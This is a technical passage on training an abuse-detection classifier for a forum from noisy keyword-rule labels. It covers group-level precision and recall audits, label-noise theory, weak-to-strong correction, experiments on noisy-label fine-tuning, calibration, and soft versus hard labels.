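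Dataset builders who already have gold labels could also use them to correct these errors. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns how much to trust each annotator on each text. It adjusts these weights to improve the classifier on the group it handles worst in a small gold-labelled set. The method achieved higher average and worst-group accuracy than the methods it was compared with, but the annotators were people and language models, not keyword rules.

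### Checking precision and recall for each group

The forum's audit of 1,400 comments would include only about 65 from the section for gay and transgender members. The functions would have labelled about 27 of these abusive, enough to suggest that precision is low there. But only about three of the 65 would be abusive comments that the functions missed, too few to estimate recall.

The moderators can take an extra sample from this section the same way as before. They read 200 of the 520 comments labelled abusive and 400 of the other 3,480, which takes 7.5 hours at 45 seconds each. Suppose 62 of the 200 and 28 of the 400 are abusive. Precision is then 31%, plus or minus about 6 points. The 28 missed comments scale up to about 240 in the whole section, so recall is about 40%, with a range of about 33% to 51%. At least one person reading the comments should know how these members talk to each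 other, or the gold labels may repeat the functions' mistakes.

Moderators who read the false alarms would find that most contain "queer". Suppose removing the word cuts the false alarms from 360 to 90, but also the abusive comments found from 160 to 120. Precision rises to 57% and recall falls to 30%. Members get fewer wrong flags but less protection, so the moderators also need a function that catches the coded attacks. Sabadin and colleagues advise developers to measure both kinds of error whenever they make a fix like this.

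A section of the forum is easy to check because the moderators know which comments belong to it, but a dialect is harder to check. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) recommends using dialect labels from people rather than a program's guesses, and the native speakers' verdicts on C4 support this recommendation.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups, each with a true error rate of 10%. With 100 comments per group, the measured error rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points through chance alone. With 400 per group, the average difference was 4.6 points. They estimate that reliably detecting one group with an error rate of 20% among others at 10% takes about 200 comments per group. That means 200 harmless comments per group to compare rates of wrong flags, and another 200 abusive ones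 to compare recall.

### Whether readable rules make bias easier to find

One argument for labelling functions is that people can read them, so a biased rule should be easier to spot than a biased annotator or neural network. The race list in CivilComments supports this. Anyone who read it would see the word "black", could guess which comments it would mislabel, and could then change that list without changing the other six.

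But reading a list only shows which groups to check. Shin and colleagues also used a list that included "gay" and "lesbian", and it had a gap of just 0.1 points because they compared comments about Black people with the rest. They didn't compare comments about gay people with the rest, where the same list might have a far larger gap.

C4's word list was public too. Readers could see that it contained slurs and sexual terms, but not how often each group used those words harmlessly. Researchers had to examine the documents the list removed to learn that. Readers also can't see which insults are missing from a list. People can read the question in a prompted function, but any bias against a dialect is inside the model that answers it.

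None of these studies tested whether people find bias sooner by reading rules than by testing a classifier. The forum's moderators needed to do both. They learned that precision in one section was only 31% by counting errors, and they could fix much of the problem quickly because they could find "queer" in the list.

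## What label errors do to a classifier in theory

The forum's labels are wrong for about 6% of comments. How many of those errors the end classifier repeats depends mainly on their pattern. Random errors can cancel out with enough data, but errors from a rule that mislabels the same wording every time will remain however much data is added.

### Random flips

Suppose a fault flips each label with the same probability *r*, below one half, whatever the comment. A classifier then disagrees with a label either because it is wrong and the label is intact, or because it is right and the label has flipped. If its true error rate is *e*, the share of labels it disagrees with is:

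(1 − *r*)*e* + *r*(1 − *e*) = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*e*

This share rises with *e*, so the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels also makes the fewest true errors. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) credits this result to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who published it in 1988. The table shows how it applies to two classifiers.

| True error | Disagreement, no flips | Disagreement, 20% flipped | Disagreement, 40% flipped |
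|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 42% |

The better classifier stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3 at 20% noise and to 1 at 40%. The chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of comments, so detecting a lead (1 − 2*r*) times as large takes 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many comments. This is about 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

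The same reasoning gives a sufficient sample size. Suppose training chooses among *H* classifiers, one of them perfect, and must avoid any with a true error of ε or more. Each of those disagrees with the labels at least ε(1 − 2*r*) more often than the perfect one does, so it is enough to measure every disagreement rate to within half that gap. With *n* comments, the chance of a larger measurement error for any one classifier is at most 2exp(−*n*ε²(1 − 2*r*)²/2). To keep the total chance of failure below δ, training needs:

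*n* ≥ 2 ln(2*H*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2*r*)²)

For 1,000 classifiers, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 comments without noise, 23,500 at 20% noise and 212,000 at 40%. The last figure is more than twice the number of comments in the forum. Fewer comments may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the classifier with the fewest disagreements. Diochnos shows that finding it can be impractically slow even for simple rules, so developers usually minimise a smoother measure of error. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite a proof that with linear classifiers and many common measures of this kind, random label flips can lead to a classifier that does little better than guessing. Their own results avoid the problem by assuming a more flexible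 classifier.

### Errors that depend on the true class

Let *p* be a comment's true probability of abuse, meaning the share of abusive comments among all those that look the same to the classifier. Let *a* be the share of abusive comments that the labels miss, and *b* the share of harmless comments that they wrongly mark as abusive. Under class-conditional noise, these rates are the same for every comment in a class. A comment gets an "abusive" label if it is abusive and the label is right, or if it is harmless and the label is wrong. The probability of an "abusive" label is therefore:

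(1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*

With enough data, a classifier trained on these labels learns this probability instead of *p*. In the forum's audit, *a* was 0.425 and *b* was 0.021, so the formula becomes 0.554*p* + 0.021.

| True probability of abuse | Probability of an "abusive" label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.575 |

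If the moderators flag every comment that scores above 0.5, they will flag only those whose true probability of abuse exceeds 0.86. A comment that is 80% likely to be abusive would score 0.46 and stay up. Lowering the score threshold to 0.30 would flag comments whose true probability of abuse exceeds 0.5, as intended.

The ranking of comments doesn't change, because the formula rises with *p* whenever *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) uses the same fact in physics, where the only remaining difficulty is finding the right threshold. The threshold also stays the same when both classes have the same noise rate. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that, in this case, a true probability of 0.5 still gives a score of 0.5.

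The accuracy of the forum's corrected cut depends on the audit. The audit's range for *a* was 35% to 49%, so a cut at 0.30 could correspond to a true probability anywhere from 0.44 to 0.57. A developer who mistook the share of "abusive" labels that are wrong (25%) for *b* would move the cut to 0.41 and flag only comments with a true probability above about 0.71. Developers can also build *a* and *b* into the training, but they need the same estimates.

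The forum's errors are not class-conditional, although everything above treats them as if they were. The labels miss 250 (4%) of the 6,000 abusive comments that contain a listed insult or threat, and all 4,000 of those that don't. The average miss rate of 42.5% describes neither group, and lowering the cut may not recover the 4,000.

### Errors that repeat with the wording

Suppose the forum labels a comment abusive if it contains a word from the insult list and harmless otherwise. Then *a* is 0 and *b* is 1 for comments with a listed word, while *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 for the rest. In both cases *a* and *b* add up to 1, so the term (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* is 0. The label then depends only on whether a listed word is present and, as Menon and colleagues point out, carries no information about *p*.

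A classifier that takes every word as input and trains on unlimited data will therefore learn the word list. It will flag the same 5,000 abusive and 2,700 harmless comments as the list.

Careless annotators who missed a random 50% of abusive comments and wrongly flagged a random 3% of harmless ones would also make 7,700 errors. But a classifier trained on enough of their labels could rank comments correctly, and setting its cut-off at 0.265 would make it as accurate as one trained on correct labels. A classifier trained on the word list's labels gives every comment a score of 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off doesn't change its predictions.

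Label errors may be undetectable from the noisy labels alone. If labels are flipped at random, a perfect classifier disagrees with a share *r* of them, so the lowest disagreement rate that any classifier achieves estimates the noise rate. When the word list assigns the labels, a classifier that copies the list disagrees with none of them, so the same estimate would be 0%, although 7.7% of the labels are wrong.

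Menon and colleagues prove that error rates can vary between comments without changing which classifier is most accurate, as long as each comment's label is equally likely to flip in either direction and that probability is below one half. For example, if annotators flipped 40% of labels on sarcastic comments and 5% on all others, the most accurate classifier would be the same as with correct labels. However, this holds only for a threshold of 0.5. To flag everything with a true probability above 0.3, moderators would need to set the threshold on probabilities learned from the noisy labels at 0.46 for sarcastic comments and 0.32 for the rest.

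Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much information about the true class survives in each item's label. With two classes, they use the ratio:

(probability of an "abusive" label − 0.5) / (true probability − 0.5)

If the result is negative, meaning that the more likely label is wrong, they set it to 0. For random flips the ratio is 1 − 2*r*, which is also the factor by which the gap between classifiers shrinks. They prove that a classifier's extra error has two parts. One part shrinks as the number of labels grows, though more slowly where the ratio is low. The other part comes from items whose more likely label is wrong, and more data doesn't reduce it. With the insult list, those items are the 7,700 mislabelled comments, assuming the text determines each comment's true class.

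Mistakes by people can be much easier to overcome. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of photographs in ten categories, where about 40% of the human labels were wrong. They estimated that the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4% of the photographs, so a classifier could average out most of the errors.

In general, a better training method can't remove the part of the error that remains however many noisy labels are added. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove this by constructing two situations that produce identical labels. For example, suppose half of the forum's comments that quote song lyrics have an "abusive" label. This could happen if 62.5% of them are abusive and the labels miss a fifth of those, or if only 37.5% are abusive and the labels wrongly flag a fifth of the harmless ones. The best classifier would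 flag these comments in the first case but not in the second. No number of noisy labels is enough to tell which case is real, but reading 100 of the comments probably is.

### How a classifier can be more accurate than its labels

A classifier trained on labels from a word list does not always reproduce them, because its inputs may not show which comments contain the listed words. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives an example with film reviews, in which the word "incredible" gets a positive label and "horrible" a negative one. A classifier whose inputs are individual words can put all its weight on those two and reproduce the labels exactly, but a simple classifier whose only input is a numerical summary of each review's meaning can't fit the labels perfectly.

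Suppose 1,000 short, hostile replies on the forum look the same to the classifier, and 900 of them are abusive. If listed insults appear in these replies by chance, the labels might miss the usual 42.5% of the abusive replies and wrongly flag 2.1% of the harmless ones. About 520 replies then get an "abusive" label, and about 615 of the 1,000 labels are correct. The classifier gives every reply a score of 0.52, so with a threshold of 0.5 it flags them all and is correct for the 900 that are abusive.

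The same process can also make the classifier less accurate than its labels. If only 700 of the replies are abusive, all the replies score 0.41. With a cut at 0.5, the classifier flags none of them and classifies only 300 correctly, although about 696 of the labels are correct. With a cut at 0.30, it would classify 700 correctly. Errors that appear random given the classifier's inputs behave like class-conditional noise, so they can still require a lower cut.

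Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for linear classifiers and squared error. They split the labels' error into a part that the classifier can reproduce and a part that it can't. It inherits all of the first part and filters out the rest. It also has some error of its own, *A*, which it would have even with correct labels:

labels' error = inherited part + filtered part

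classifier's error = *A* + inherited part

The classifier is more accurate than its labels when the filtered part is larger than *A*. In one example, two sets of weak labellers have the same average error of 5, but the classifier's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

This weakens the case for choosing labelling functions, or weighting them in a label model, by accuracy alone. A function that makes many scattered mistakes could produce a better classifier than one that makes fewer mistakes in a pattern the classifier can learn. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone can't show which labellers best suit a given classifier, but a few gold labels can.

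In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that fit a weighted sum of random features. They found conditions under which a model trained on another model's labels improves with more data at the best possible rate, even if the labelling model doesn't improve at all.

### Learning from similar comments

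A classifier can also correct a wrong label when similar comments have the right one. Suppose "Please do us all a favour and leave" is labelled "harmless" because it contains "please", while "Do us all a favour and leave, loser" is labelled "abusive". A classifier that treats the two comments alike can't reproduce the first label without misclassifying the second comment.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* turns this idea into a theory. Each comment has neighbours, such as its paraphrases. A classifier is robust on a comment if it gives the comment and its neighbours the same label. The theory also needs the correctly and wrongly labelled comments to be well connected, a property called expansion. If a set contains a large enough share of the correctly labelled comments in a class, its neighbours must include at least *c* times that share of the wrongly labelled comments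 in the class.

The paper calls the resulting improvement pseudolabel correction. The forum has 6,200 abusive comments with at least one vote, of which 5,750 have the right label and 450 the wrong one. If a fully robust classifier is right about 98% of the 5,750 and *c* is 0.8, it must also be right about their neighbours, which include at least 0.8 × 98%, or 78%, of the 450. It therefore makes at most about 212 mistakes on the 6,200 comments, compared with 450 in the labels.

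The published theorem replaces the 98%, which would take gold labels to measure, with the classifier's rate of disagreement with the weak labels. If α is the share of labels in the class that are wrong, then for a fully robust classifier:

true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3*c*/2)

In the forum example, α is 7.3% and the disagreement is about 7.5%, so the limit is 6.1%. This is looser than the direct count but still below the labels' error. The full theorem adds a term for comments on which the classifier isn't robust, and another version requires only that most comments get the same label as most of their neighbours.

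The same argument applies to comments without a vote, and the paper calls this effect coverage expansion. "Nobody wants you here" has no label, but "Nobody wants you here, loser" does. If the classifier is wrong about some share of the 3,800 abusive comments without a vote, it must also be wrong about at least *c* times that share of the correctly labelled ones. It is wrong about only 2% of those, so if *c* is 0.8, it could miss at most 2.5% of the 3,800. The connection is probably much weaker here, and if *c* is 0.1, it could miss up to 20%.

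The classifier will miss some abuse, because a coded hint may have no labelled paraphrase. The theory also assumes that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong. If comments without a vote count as harmless, the functions miss 60% of the abuse in the section for gay and transgender members, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that group. Similarity can also cause errors. If the classifier treats "You're an idiot" and "He called me an idiot" as neighbours, it will get one of them wrong.

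The paper tested the theory on film reviews labelled by the words "incredible" and "horrible", using a simple classifier trained on a language model's summaries of the text. The limits in the table come from the theorems, with *c* estimated from machine-written paraphrases. The classifier's errors are the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 11% | 33% |
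| Classifier's error, reviews with a label | 4% | 35% |
| Theoretical limit | 5% | 37% |
| Classifier's error, reviews without a label | 16% | 29% |
| Theoretical limit | 37% | 33% |

The theory correctly predicted that the classifier would do better than its labels on negative reviews. It did not predict an improvement on positive reviews, where the classifier did slightly worse than its labels. On reviews without a label, the classifier did much better than guessing. But this was a single task. The method for estimating *c* may also miss the most weakly connected groups, so the true limits could be higher.

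### The data programming theorem

In its simplest form, the 2016 theorem of Ratner and colleagues covers a linear classifier trained on soft labels. It assumes two equally common classes, and labelling functions that each vote on 30% to 50% of items and are right on 80% to 90% of those. The label model must describe the votes correctly, and training must bring the loss on the soft labels within a small amount χ of its minimum. The theorem also assumes that, once the votes are known, the text gives no further information about the true class.

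For *m* functions and a chosen precision ε, the number of unlabelled items must be at least:

*n* ≥ (356/ε²) × ln(*m*/(3ε))

The classifier's expected loss is then at most χ + ε/(27ρ) above the best possible, where ρ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ratner and colleagues state this version for at least 2,000 functions to keep the constants simple, and a fuller version covers fewer functions. With 2,000 functions, tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number of items required from about 313,000 to 1.35 million, roughly the same fourfold increase that hand labels would need.

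The assumption about the text makes the soft labels safe to train on. On the forum, 5,412 comments have a vote from the insult list alone, and each gets a soft label of 0.70. If the assumption held, 70% of these comments would be abusive regardless of the rest of their text, so 0.70 would be the right target for all of them.

The moderators can test this assumption by reading 100 of these comments where "you" comes shortly before the insult and 100 where "I" does. If about 90 of the first group and 15 of the second are abusive, the assumption is false. "You're an idiot" and "I was an idiot to buy this phone" would still both have a target of 0.70, and training on more comments would only bring a flexible classifier's predictions closer to 0.70 for both.

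*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out that the assumption would also mean a classifier that reads the same text as the labelling functions could add nothing to their votes. The lung X-ray classifier would still be useful because it can label new images that have no written report.

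## What experiments show about label errors and accuracy

Researchers can measure the damage from label errors directly. They replace some correct labels in the training data with wrong ones, train a classifier, and test it on correctly labelled data. Repeating this with random and systematic errors tests the theory's prediction that random errors do less harm.

### Random flips and word lists

In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, meaning they trained this existing language model further on each new task. For English news articles (AG-News) and film reviews (IMDB), they changed correct labels at random. For news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two African languages, they used labels from word lists. For example, headlines were labelled "Africa" if they contained a name from a list of African countries and capitals. People had also labelled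 these headlines, so the researchers knew which weak labels were wrong.

| Data | Source of errors | Wrong labels | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | random, to any other class | 40% | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| AG-News | random, to any other class | 70% | 94.4% | 85.5% |
| AG-News | random, to one fixed other class | 40% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| AG-News | random, to one fixed other class | 45% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
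| Film reviews | random | 45% | 94.0% | 80.1% |
| Yorùbá headlines | word lists | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% |
| Hausa headlines | word lists | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% |

BERT lost about 9 points of accuracy on AG-News when 70% of the training labels were wrong. AG-News has four topics, so 30% of the articles on each topic kept the right label and about 23% got each of the three wrong labels. The right label was still the most common, and 108,000 training articles were enough for most of the errors to average out. The film reviews are a better guide to the forum because they have only two classes. When 45% of their labels were wrong, right labels outnumbered wrong ones by 55 to 45, and BERT lost 14 points.

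On the Hausa headlines, BERT lost 37 points with half the labels wrong. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues looked at the loss on each training example, which is high when the classifier gives the example's label a low probability. If the classifier has learned the real pattern, wrong labels should have a high loss. On AG-News with 70% random errors, a wrongly labelled article had a higher loss than a correctly labelled one more than 90% of the time. Loss was much less effective at separating the word-list errors from correct labels, so BERT was learning both at similar rates. The researchers suggest that errors tied to particular words are easier to learn.

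This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The Hausa training set had 2,045 headlines, about a fiftieth the size of AG-News. The texts were also shorter, and the researchers used a multilingual version of BERT. For the topic "Nigeria", wrong labels outnumbered right ones. Random errors might have done just as much damage with such a small dataset, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this by adding random errors to the Hausa labels.

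They also tested four methods for handling noisy labels. Two add a table of error rates to the classifier, one using the true rates and the other learning them during training. Co-teaching trains two classifiers that choose low-loss examples for each other. Label smoothing mixes a little of every class into each label. The largest gain was 4 points on AG-News, from the table of true error rates, which real users wouldn't have. No method gained more than about 1 point on the Yorùbá headlines, and none helped on the Hausa ones, where co-teaching cut accuracy from 47.0% to 31.7%. Co-teaching assumes that wrong labels have a high loss, but this was much less true of the word-list errors.

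Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, had slightly more success on the same headlines. Their best method trains two classifiers together, mainly on examples they agree on. It gained 2 points on Hausa and 3 on Yorùbá. Deleting the examples with the highest loss hardly helped, because it removed correct labels too and only reduced the share of wrong Hausa labels from 50% to 47%.

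Agro and Aldarmaki also imitated human mistakes by replacing correct labels with ones that crowd workers had chosen. When BERT had to identify parts of speech in tweets, such errors in 10% of the labels cut its accuracy from 91.0% to 82.1%, and errors in 30% cut it to 73.0%. When it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, errors in 30% of the labels cut accuracy only from 85.0% to 82.0%. The researchers suggest the drop was smaller because many labels in the second task were ambiguous to begin with, but that task also had about 30 times as many training examples, which could explain the difference. They didn't test random errors on either task.

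### Different errors on the same data

Comparing several kinds of error on one dataset avoids most of these problems. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, using SemEval, a set of sentences that each express one of nine relations between two things. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,749 sentences and averaged five runs for each kind of error.

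| Source of labels | Labels that are right | Classifier's accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 50% | 65.1% | +15.1 |
| Flips that depend on the sentence | 50% | 59.8% | +9.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, a language model | 47.5% | 51.6% | +4.1 |
| Flips to a similar class | 50% | 41.0% | −9.0 |
| Majority vote of 164 labelling functions | 82.5% | 84.1% | +1.6 |

The last column shows how far the classifier improved on its labels. It corrected many of the random errors but few of Llama's. Ye and colleagues also tried labels from four other language models. The difference ranged from −0.4 to +7.6 points, always smaller than with random flips or flips that depend on the sentence. This supports the theory, since a language model tends to make the same mistake on similar sentences.

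The experiment's design partly explains the poor result for flips to a similar class. When exactly half of the labels in a class move to one other class, the right and wrong labels are equally common, so training doesn't favour the right one. The result for the labelling functions also isn't directly comparable with the other rows, because only about 17% of their labels were wrong and the experiment didn't test random flips at that rate.

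Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, made a similar comparison at lower noise rates. They fine-tuned Laya, a model that takes a message and a question, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives a probability for each possible answer. A language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training messages and the 1,065 test messages. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels, either with a random wrong answer or with the wrong answer that models trained on the original labels rated most likely. They also trained a much simpler classifier, based on counts of words and letter sequences, on the same labels.

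| Errors in the training labels | Laya's accuracy | Word-count classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20% to the most confusable answer | 79.4% | 75.8% |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, Laya lost 3.4 points if the errors were random and 7.4 if they were confusable. The word-count classifier lost 6.9 and 10.1 points, respectively. With 40% confusable errors, the word-count classifier lost 35 points, but Khan and Misri didn't train Laya on those labels.

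Confusable errors differ from random ones in that they all go to one wrong answer and that answer is easy to mistake for the right one. This experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The AG-News results suggest that the first matters little when there is plenty of data, since with 40% wrong labels BERT did equally well whether the errors went to one class or were spread over three. But AG-News had 38 times as many training examples, and the errors didn't go to a class chosen for its similarity to the right one. Khan and Misri also used the test messages to find the most easily confused answers, which may slightly exaggerate the harm.

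Random errors also did more harm when there was less data. With half of the messages, 20% random errors lowered Laya's score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4. This supports the suspicion that the small size of the Hausa dataset made its errors more harmful.

Khan and Misri asked a different language model to label the test messages to see whether real errors resemble the confusable kind. It disagreed with the original label on 3.5% of them. In 33 of these cases the question offered a choice of named answers, and the second model picked the most confusable one in 16, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The count dropped to 11 when Khan and Misri excluded the disputed messages when calculating which answers were confusable. Real errors may therefore tend to involve confusable answers, but the evidence is weak.

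The forum comments have only two classes, so a wrong label is always the other class and this distinction disappears. The effect of errors there depends on which comments are mislabelled. The closest comparison is between the first two rows of the SemEval table, where errors that depended on the sentence lowered the score by 5 points more than random errors did.

### How much results vary between runs

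Each of Laya's results with added errors comes from a single run. Four runs without added errors differed by only 0.1 points, so a 4-point gap between the two kinds of error looks large. The word-count classifier's results, averaged over three runs, also show more harm from confusable errors. But runs with many wrong labels can vary far more than runs with correct ones.

Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned three language models on 10,000 Yelp reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. They either flipped some of the labels or added typos to some of the reviews.

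| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typing errors in 40% of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Every model did clearly worse with 40% of the labels flipped, but the typing errors had almost no effect. Wrong labels are therefore a bigger concern for the forum's moderators than misspelt comments.

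Llama 2's accuracy was higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, which suggests that chance had a large effect. Li and Sen trained it three more times with 40% flipped, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. Its accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Accuracy can fall below 50% because the model writes its answer as text, and anything other than the right label counts as wrong. When it was trained on correct labels with the same three seeds, its accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.5%.

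A single run at a high noise rate is therefore weak evidence. Laya's results at 20% noise are probably more reliable, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones four to one, but no one has repeated those runs.

Accuracy also depends on which labels are wrong. The 75.5% accuracy for GPT-2 came from flipping the labels of examples with a strong influence on the model. When Li and Sen flipped 40% of labels at random, its accuracy was 82.3%.

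### A benchmark that found no clear difference

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) created TRIVIA+, a dataset for detecting when a language model's answer isn't supported by the documents it was given. It contains 3,224 answers, about 35% of them unsupported. Besides labels that several people checked, it has four sets of noisy labels. A language model produced one set. Two others imitate human error. One of these uses the labels on which a chosen annotator disagreed with the final verdict, and the other draws such labels from all the annotators. The fourth set has randomly flipped labels.

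The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, another language model, on each set and tested it on the checked labels.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by people | – | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Language model | about 25% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| One annotator's disagreements | 15% | 63.8% | 69.8% |
| Disagreements from all annotators | 15% | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 15% | 63.1% | 73.2% |

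Every noisy set of labels lowered F1 by 2 to 3 points. The language model's labels lowered it no more than the others did, although more of them were wrong. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that errors tied to the content do significantly more harm than random ones.

The test may have been too small to show a difference. It used 645 answers, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The researchers also set each classifier's cut-off to give the highest F1 on the correctly labelled test set. A good cut-off can undo some of the damage from label errors, so this may have hidden differences that would appear in practice.

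The benchmark gives much clearer results on errors in test labels. Chen and colleagues tested a prompted language model that had an F1 of 69.2% on the checked labels. Its F1 appeared to be 92.9% when the test labels came from a language model given nearly the same prompt. Random errors in the test labels lowered its measured F1 to 61.3%.

### What the results have in common

In all these experiments, the overall noise rate is a poor predictor of how much label errors hurt a classifier. BERT withstood 70% wrong labels on AG-News but lost 10 points when 33% of the labels were wrong on the Yorùbá headlines. Errors do less harm when the right label is clearly the most common one among similar items and when there are many training items.

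None of the experiments compared keyword rules with random flips at the same noise rate on the same data. The closest comparison is on SemEval, where a classifier trained on Llama's labels was 13 points less accurate than one trained on randomly flipped labels, although the share of wrong labels was almost the same. Keyword errors probably do more harm than random ones, but that conclusion still depends partly on theory.

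### What average accuracy hides

Most of these studies report only accuracy, on tasks whose classes are often about the same size. On the forum, where abuse is rare, label errors could cut the end classifier's recall from 60% to 40% while lowering its accuracy only from 94% to 92%.

At the same noise rate, a rare class also ends up with a larger share of wrong labels. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, more than two thirds of the forum's "abusive" labels would be wrong, compared with a fifth in a balanced two-class dataset.

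Accuracy also doesn't show whether a classifier's probabilities can be trusted. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are abusive. Khan and Misri compared Laya's accuracy with its average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer.

| Errors in the training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
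| None added | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 |
| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 |
| 20% to the most confusable answer | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 |

Laya was overconfident when trained without added label errors and underconfident when trained with them. The theory predicts such a shift because, if 40% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier can't predict the labels with much more than 60% confidence. Laya's accuracy suffers less because the model always picks the most probable answer, however low its probability. But the forum flags comments only when their predicted probability of abuse is above a fixed cut-off, so lower probabilities would make it miss abuse.

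Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, can also hide this shift because it averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy and ignores its direction. With 10% random errors added, Laya went from overconfident to underconfident, but its expected calibration error only changed from 7.0% to 6.4%.

Part of the shift may come from how Khan and Misri calibrated the model. Laya's training adjusts the model's probabilities on a held-back part of the training data, which contained the same share of wrong labels. *LWCal* (2026) tested three standard calibration methods on nine tasks with tabular data and found that they can be unreliable when the calibration labels are wrong. The forum's moderators should therefore calibrate their classifier on gold labels.

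A classifier trained on labels from keyword rules won't necessarily be underconfident. In theory, one that learns to copy a keyword list is very confident, even where the list is wrong. None of these experiments measured calibration after training on such labels.

Label errors can also affect some groups more than others. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), Adebayo, Hall and colleagues randomly flipped training labels in five datasets, including CivilComments, and measured calibration separately for the largest and smallest groups. On every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group, and flipping 5% of the labels was enough for a significant change. The researchers suggest that a small group has too few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

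These flips were random and spread evenly over all groups. Labelling functions can worsen the problem by making more mistakes about one group than another, as the list of words about race did on CivilComments.

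## Training on labels known to be partly wrong

The moderators have 44,082 comments with at least one vote, and about 5% of the combined labels are wrong. Before training, they have to decide whether to use these labels as probabilities or as yes-or-no answers.

### Hard or soft labels

A hard label is a plain "abusive" or "harmless". Ordinary training on hard labels minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label. For soft labels, Ratner and colleagues use a noise-aware loss, which weights the log loss for each possible class by its probability. If *q* is the soft label and *s* is the classifier's probability of abuse:

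loss = −*q* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

A comment that only the insult list flags has a soft label of 0.70. If the classifier gives it a probability of 0.90:

loss = 0.70 × 0.105 + 0.30 × 2.303 ≈ 0.76

| Classifier's probability of abuse | Loss, soft label 0.70 | Loss, hard label "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

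The loss with the soft label is lowest when the classifier predicts a 0.70 probability of abuse, whereas with the hard label it keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Hard labels would therefore train the classifier to be certain that all such comments are abusive, although 30% of them are harmless.

Soft labels only help if the probabilities are roughly right. *SepLL* (Stephan, Kougia and Roth, 2022) lists results for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, trained to detect text-message spam. RoBERTa's F1 was 94.2% with majority-vote labels and 28.3% with labels from data programming.

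The moderators can check their probabilities against the audit. About 283 of the 400 audited "abusive" comments should have a vote from the insult list alone, and if the probabilities are right, about 200 of those are abusive. If the readers found only 120, the moderators could use the measured share, 0.42, as the soft label for every comment with a vote from the insult list alone.

### When to stop training

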